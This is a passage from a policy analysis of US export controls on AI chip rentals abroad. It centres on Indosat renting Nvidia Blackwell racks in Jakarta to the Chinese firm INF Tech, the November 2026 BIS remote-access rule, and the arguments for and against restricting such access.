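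Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are excluded from the license requirement, provided the exporter reports the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore equip its own data center in Jakarta without this license, while Indosat, with its Qatari and Hong Kong owners, can't. The exclusion depends on who receives the chips, so buying from an American seller such as Aivres doesn't exempt Indosat.

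The exclusion also applies only to the country requirement. An American company that rented 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta to INF Tech would still come under § 744.24. The two requirements combine as follows:

| Situation | License under § 744.24? | License because of Indonesia? |
|---|---|---|
| Indosat keeps serving INF Tech on the 32 existing racks | Yes, by about February 17, 2027 | No |
| Indosat orders new racks for Indonesian customers | No | Yes |
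| Indosat orders 32 new racks for INF Tech | Yes | Yes |
| A US company equips its own Jakarta data center, with no Chinese customers | No | No, if the exporter reports it |
| The same US company rents 32 racks there to INF Tech | Yes | No |

The country requirement doesn't apply to the existing racks while they stay where they are, because they arrived before it took effect. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement covers transfers within the five countries as well as shipments to them, so Indosat would probably need a license to sell the racks to another Indonesian company. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect could qualify for a 30-day saving clause, which expires around December 19, 2026, but orders still in a warehouse could not.

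### The shipment halt and Zankore

A halt in server shipments soon became a larger obstacle to new orders than the licensing requirement. Nvidia told manufacturing partners such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report cited in a Reuters story that The Straits Times carried. Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment outside business hours.

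The reported halt goes further than the rule, which allows licensed shipments. It may simply give Nvidia and its partners time to work out how to comply. The destinations named did not include Brazil, the fifth country in the rule.

For Indosat, the halt matters most because of Zankore, its joint venture with Nvidia. Telecompaper's *IOH, Nokia, Nvidia launch Zankore AI joint venture* reports that Ooredoo is investing $800 million and that the venture will sell computing power across the Asia-Pacific region, starting with Southeast Asia. If a GB200 rack and its cooling use about 160 kilowatts, the gigawatt of capacity Zankore is aiming for would power about 6,000 racks, nearly 200 times as many as INF Tech uses. Almost all of that hardware has not yet reached Indonesia.

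Nvidia's participation would not qualify Zankore for the exclusion unless Nvidia or another American company were its ultimate parent, and there is no published evidence that one is. The venture will probably need licenses for its chips in Indonesia, and a plan to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies would be a second reason to require them. Delays would be expensive because Zankore has already arranged a loan for hardware that it may not be able to import on schedule.

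BIS will decide both whether Indosat may keep serving INF Tech and on chips for Zankore, so it has much more leverage over INF Tech's racks than it would if Indosat had no plans to expand. Indosat seems unlikely to continue as before after the deadline, because it would be risking a venture worth billions of dollars for one customer using $100 million of servers.

The Indonesian government has responded mildly. On November 27, the communication and digital affairs minister, Meutya Hafid, announced three measures, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). Ministries will agree on a national position, the government will tighten its oversight of digital infrastructure, and officials will ask Washington to clarify how licensing will work. The companies had given her ministry no direct official notice of the shipment halt.

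Hafid also reassured the public that most AI services people use, including recommender systems, fall outside the rule, which is only partly true. BIS exempts recommender systems from the data center control, but it excludes only American companies from the country requirement, whatever the chips are for. An Indonesian online retailer that wants new Nvidia servers for its recommendations would still need its supplier to get a license.

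The second measure could affect INF Tech directly. Hafid urged data center operators to know who their customers are and what they use the computing power for, principles Antara News reports as "Know Your Customer" and "Know Your Customer's Workload". Indosat already knows who INF Tech is, but to check its workload, Indosat would have to find out which models INF Tech trains in Jakarta, which neither company has disclosed. The Indonesian government has its own reason to insist on such checks, since BIS has warned that countries tolerating evasion of the rule could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

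## Should the United States restrict remote access to chips abroad?

The United States now requires licenses for large-scale remote access by Chinese companies, but the policy could still change. BIS is taking comments on its rule until January, and the Senate has not voted on the Remote Access Security Act. Supporters of tighter controls include the AI developer Anthropic, the bill's sponsor Mike Lawler, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China. Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, are the best-known opponents. The case for restrictions depends largely on how heavily Chinese developers rely on rented chips, which nobody has measured directly.

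### How much Chinese developers depend on rented chips

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The lower figure comes from rentals that journalists have reported. For the upper figure, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025, then subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out computing power, and the chips that leading American labs use. The upper figure is the most that Chinese companies could conceivably rent, so it is weak evidence of how much they actually rent.

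King thinks the true number is probably near the low end and cites a simulation by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk that gave about 1 million. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, also gives 1 million for 2026 and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, renting 670,000 H100-equivalents would increase China's computing power by about 60 percent, which implies a base of roughly 1.1 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, and that these made up a third of the country's total. That implies a base of about 2 million, which the same rentals would increase by a third. The estimates may cover different chips or years. Either way, renting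 gives Chinese companies about as much computing power as smuggling does.

INF Tech accounts for very little of this. Its 92 million TPP equals about 5,800 H100s, less than 1 percent of King's lower figure.

Reports about individual developers give more direct evidence. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had trained on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, according to 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article from the business magazine Caijing. People in the data center industry told the magazine that many Chinese companies train models abroad and run them at home, which takes less computing power.

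Moonshot and its competitor Z.ai reportedly expect delays if they lose remote access to chips abroad. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites the German outlet heise, which cites Reuters and The Information, whose reports relied on insiders. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and is now aiming for the end of the year, but the new restrictions could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Moonshot lost all computing power abroad, the time between its top models could grow from six months to twelve or more, and Kimi K4 would arrive in mid-2027.

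These dates are not official company forecasts, and the Moonshot figure is a worst case. Cornelißen also attributes the slowdown partly to protections against distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Still, a company that expects its development cycle to double without foreign chips has no equally good substitute at home.

### The case for restriction

The main argument for restricting remote access is that it is inconsistent to ban the sale of a chip but allow the rental of its computing power. Tan (2026) gives this argument in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis that opens with INF Tech. Lawler has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. Moolenaar welcomed the November rule for closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's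 *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

INF Tech's case supports this argument well, since the company could not have imported into China the Blackwell chips it uses in Jakarta. Renting chips is not a full substitute for owning them because, as Tan notes, autonomous weapons and some battlefield systems need chips on site. Renting comes close for training, because INF Tech can copy the finished model to Shanghai and run it on other hardware.

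How much the United States should worry about this particular cluster is a separate question. Tan considers 2,300 Blackwell chips enough to fine-tune, or adapt, an existing frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. A company might do more than Tan suggests by running the full cluster for months, but the specialized models INF Tech has described probably need far less computing power than a frontier model.

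Tom's Hardware reports that critics of the deal also argue that Beijing can compel any Chinese company to cooperate with the state. INF Tech says it does no military research, but that statement covers only its current work. Beijing could later demand the company's finished models, its staff's expertise or time on the servers in Jakarta.

This argument is too broad because it applies to every Chinese company and every American product. On its own, it would justify barring a Chinese retailer from renting a web server. It is more useful when combined with a limit on computing power, because the state gains little by commandeering a small customer. INF Tech's cluster is well above BIS's limit of 12 million TPP, but models for financial analysis would have only modest military value.

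Some supporters are more concerned with the race to build the most capable AI. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls believe that AI may soon build its own successors, giving the leader a decisive advantage. If so, the United States has a limited time to use its lead in computing power. Anthropic also wants developers to slow down for safety, and on this view American companies can do that only if Chinese ones slow down too. This is a serious reason to restrict Moonshot or ByteDance, but it has little to do with INF Tech, which doesn't have enough chips to compete at the frontier and, as far as is known, doesn't aim to.

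### The case against

Nvidia argues that strict controls give markets to foreign competitors. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the export rules allow clouds to operate outside controlled countries "by design" and that winning those clouds' business will decide the AI race. The spokesperson added that controls had already forfeited the Chinese market and that "America cannot afford to lose all of Asia next."

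Nvidia has a financial interest in this position, though that doesn't make it wrong. The best reply is that Asian data centers currently have few alternatives to American chips. Tan says Chinese suppliers face a severe shortage of AI chips for export, but warns that Southeast Asian countries could eventually turn away from both American chips and American technical standards. BIS also lets American-owned data centers in the region keep buying without the new country license, so Nvidia would lose only some of its customers there.

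#### Domestic Chinese chips

Huang also argues that tighter controls would speed up the growth of China's chip industry and waste a chance to keep the country dependent on American computing power. Supporters of controls answer that Beijing is pursuing self-reliance anyway. Tan reports that Beijing has told Chinese companies to use more domestic chips and responded without much enthusiasm to the offer of Nvidia's H200. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said some policymakers felt misled by the claim that chip sales would hold back China's industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

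China's industry still lags far behind. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier 2026) estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center.

Rhodium Group modeled two US policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies would rent computing power through large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the government would enforce controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw licenses for H200 sales. The table gives US computing power in 2030 as a multiple of what Chinese companies would have.

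| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given rate of Chinese production, the stricter policy leaves the United States further ahead, but Huang argues that the policy changes the rate. If he is entirely right, and strict controls turn slow growth into fast growth, the United States would still have five times China's computing power in 2030 under either policy. Its lead before then would be much larger under strict controls. In the model, the United States has 12 times China's computing power in 2027 under strict controls and 7 times under loose ones.

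Even on an assumption very favorable to Huang, restriction does no worse by 2030. It might do worse after that, because China would have a stronger industry that could keep growing. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a CSIS report by Wessner (2026), concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. The model also combines remote access with smuggling and H200 sales, so restricting rentals alone would have a smaller effect.

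#### Watching customers and cutting them off

A company that rents out chips can observe its customers and end their service, whereas smuggled chips are beyond Washington's reach. Tan describes two advantages that the United States might give up by restricting rentals. American intelligence agencies can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect information about foreigners from US cloud providers, which could give them a view of Chinese AI development. The government could also wait to cut off access until Chinese AI becomes more threatening, since it can use the threat of a cutoff only once.

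Both advantages are much weaker in INF Tech's case. It rents computing power from Indosat, not an American cloud company, and Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer third countries because the American government can collect less information there. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government can't know how Chinese customers use rented computing power unless it can look into the providers' operations. BIS can threaten Indosat's future supplies, but it can't itself switch off the servers in Jakarta. If access were cut off late, INF Tech would also keep every model it had already trained.

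The argument better supports the looser policy in Rhodium Group's model, which would move Chinese customers to American providers. Those customers would have no reason to move, however, unless the government also closed off unregulated rentals elsewhere. Opponents of the November rule who value oversight therefore have a good case for licenses with reporting conditions, but a weak case for leaving arrangements like INF Tech's alone.

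#### Costs to Indonesia and the risk of retaliation

Garcia Herrero writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that Chinese companies dominate Southeast Asia's market for rented computing power, and that BIS's threshold is low enough to catch almost any AI data center that serves them. Many of these customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years, according to Tan. The Financial Times reported that the British company Nscale has about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers, including one under which Tencent will use 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia (relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms*, 2026). The Tencent deal covers more than two and a half times as many chips as INF Tech uses.

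If the United States restricted remote access, data centers might struggle to find other tenants, and Indonesian companies might not benefit from the freed capacity. In the Jakarta deal, Indosat reportedly bought the racks only after INF Tech had signed, which suggests that it did not expect enough local demand to fill them. Without a Chinese tenant, Indonesia might have had no racks at all. But the United States arguably has no duty to supply hardware for a business built on renting it to companies that can't buy it. It would still be wise to give the region's governments more notice than they had in November.

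China could also retaliate. When the United States extended the Entity List to majority-owned subsidiaries in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths. Tan notes that the US defense industry depends on magnets, and China controls 93 percent of the world's magnet manufacturing. Any major control on China carries this risk, so it is more relevant to timing and to what Washington might trade away than to whether rentals matter. Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to help keep the Trump administration from committing fully to either policy.

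### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

The administration weakened its argument from consistency in January 2026, when BIS eased its policy on selling some chips to China. The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips (Federal Register, 2026). A chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it moves data to and from memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Blackwell chips in INF Tech's racks have a TPP of roughly 40,000, so they don't qualify.

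BIS attached conditions. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, and applicants must list remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China or any of seven other places, including Russia and Iran. BIS was therefore treating remote use as a security issue ten months before it wrote a general rule about it.

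The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded in February that reopening H200 sales while Congress moved against remote access sent "mixed signals" about American aims. The numbers support this. Licenses reportedly allow up to 75,000 H200s per customer, according to King. At about 16,000 TPP each, that makes

75,000 × 16,000 = 1.2 billion TPP,

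or 13 times INF Tech's cluster. These chips would be inside China, where the United States could neither watch them nor easily cut them off.

The rules also treat similar customers differently. BIS would review an application case by case if INF Tech wanted to buy H200s for use in Shanghai, but it kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies that want to use them elsewhere. Under the November rule, BIS also reviews case by case an application to supply Indosat with far more powerful Blackwell chips that INF Tech would rent.

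A defender could say that the policy is to sell China older chips and withhold the newest, and that unrestricted rentals defeat it. Tan adds that if Chinese companies couldn't rent something stronger, they would value H200 licenses more, which would give Washington a better bargaining tool. This position is coherent, but it makes the November rule part of a bargaining strategy as well as a way to keep dangerous capabilities from China.

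The H200 policy seems to have remained in place despite later changes. Rhodium Group's stricter scenario includes a rollback of H200 licenses, which implies that they were still available in early December 2026. BIS has only tightened its position on Blackwell, first with the May guidance on Chinese-headquartered companies and then with the remote access rule.

### Can restriction work?

The November rule depends on identifying a customer's ultimate parent. A data center can ask for registration papers and a chart of owners, compare them with public company registers, and require the customer to certify the information and report any change. INF Tech would be an easy case because a Shanghai company signed the contract in its own name, but a company like Aivres would be harder to trace because its ownership is largely undisclosed.

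Morrison Foerster explains that the license requirement for new chips depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. But the data center, not the exporter, deals with the customer, so a server maker must ask its buyers about their clients, and those buyers may consider the answers confidential.

BIS would have to check all this with limited staff. Tan reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found the bureau strained by enforcing hardware controls alone. Rentals are harder to inspect because no shipment crosses a border when a new customer logs in.

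Political will to enforce restrictions is another problem. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List on November 23, after the matter had become public. BIS must also enforce a rule that other departments wrote. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says they have never seen such an arrangement.

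The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS license the service itself, but only for "infrastructure as a service", in which the customer rents bare machines. IAPS recommends also covering managed platforms, where the provider runs the software and the customer supplies the data and the model, because companies can train models on those too.

Companies complain that they get too little help complying. A week before BIS released its rule, the CSIS analysis *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) described the Commerce Department as emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry. Cloud providers have reason to share this complaint, because BIS took a year to clarify whether the headquarters rule still applied. They now need to know how far up a chain of owners they must look and what evidence is enough.

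Tan suggests that BIS examine applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier models. This would let a small staff focus on the customers that matter most and spare many data centers the paperwork. It would also require a threshold far above 12 million TPP, perhaps high enough to leave INF Tech's 32 racks outside the rule.
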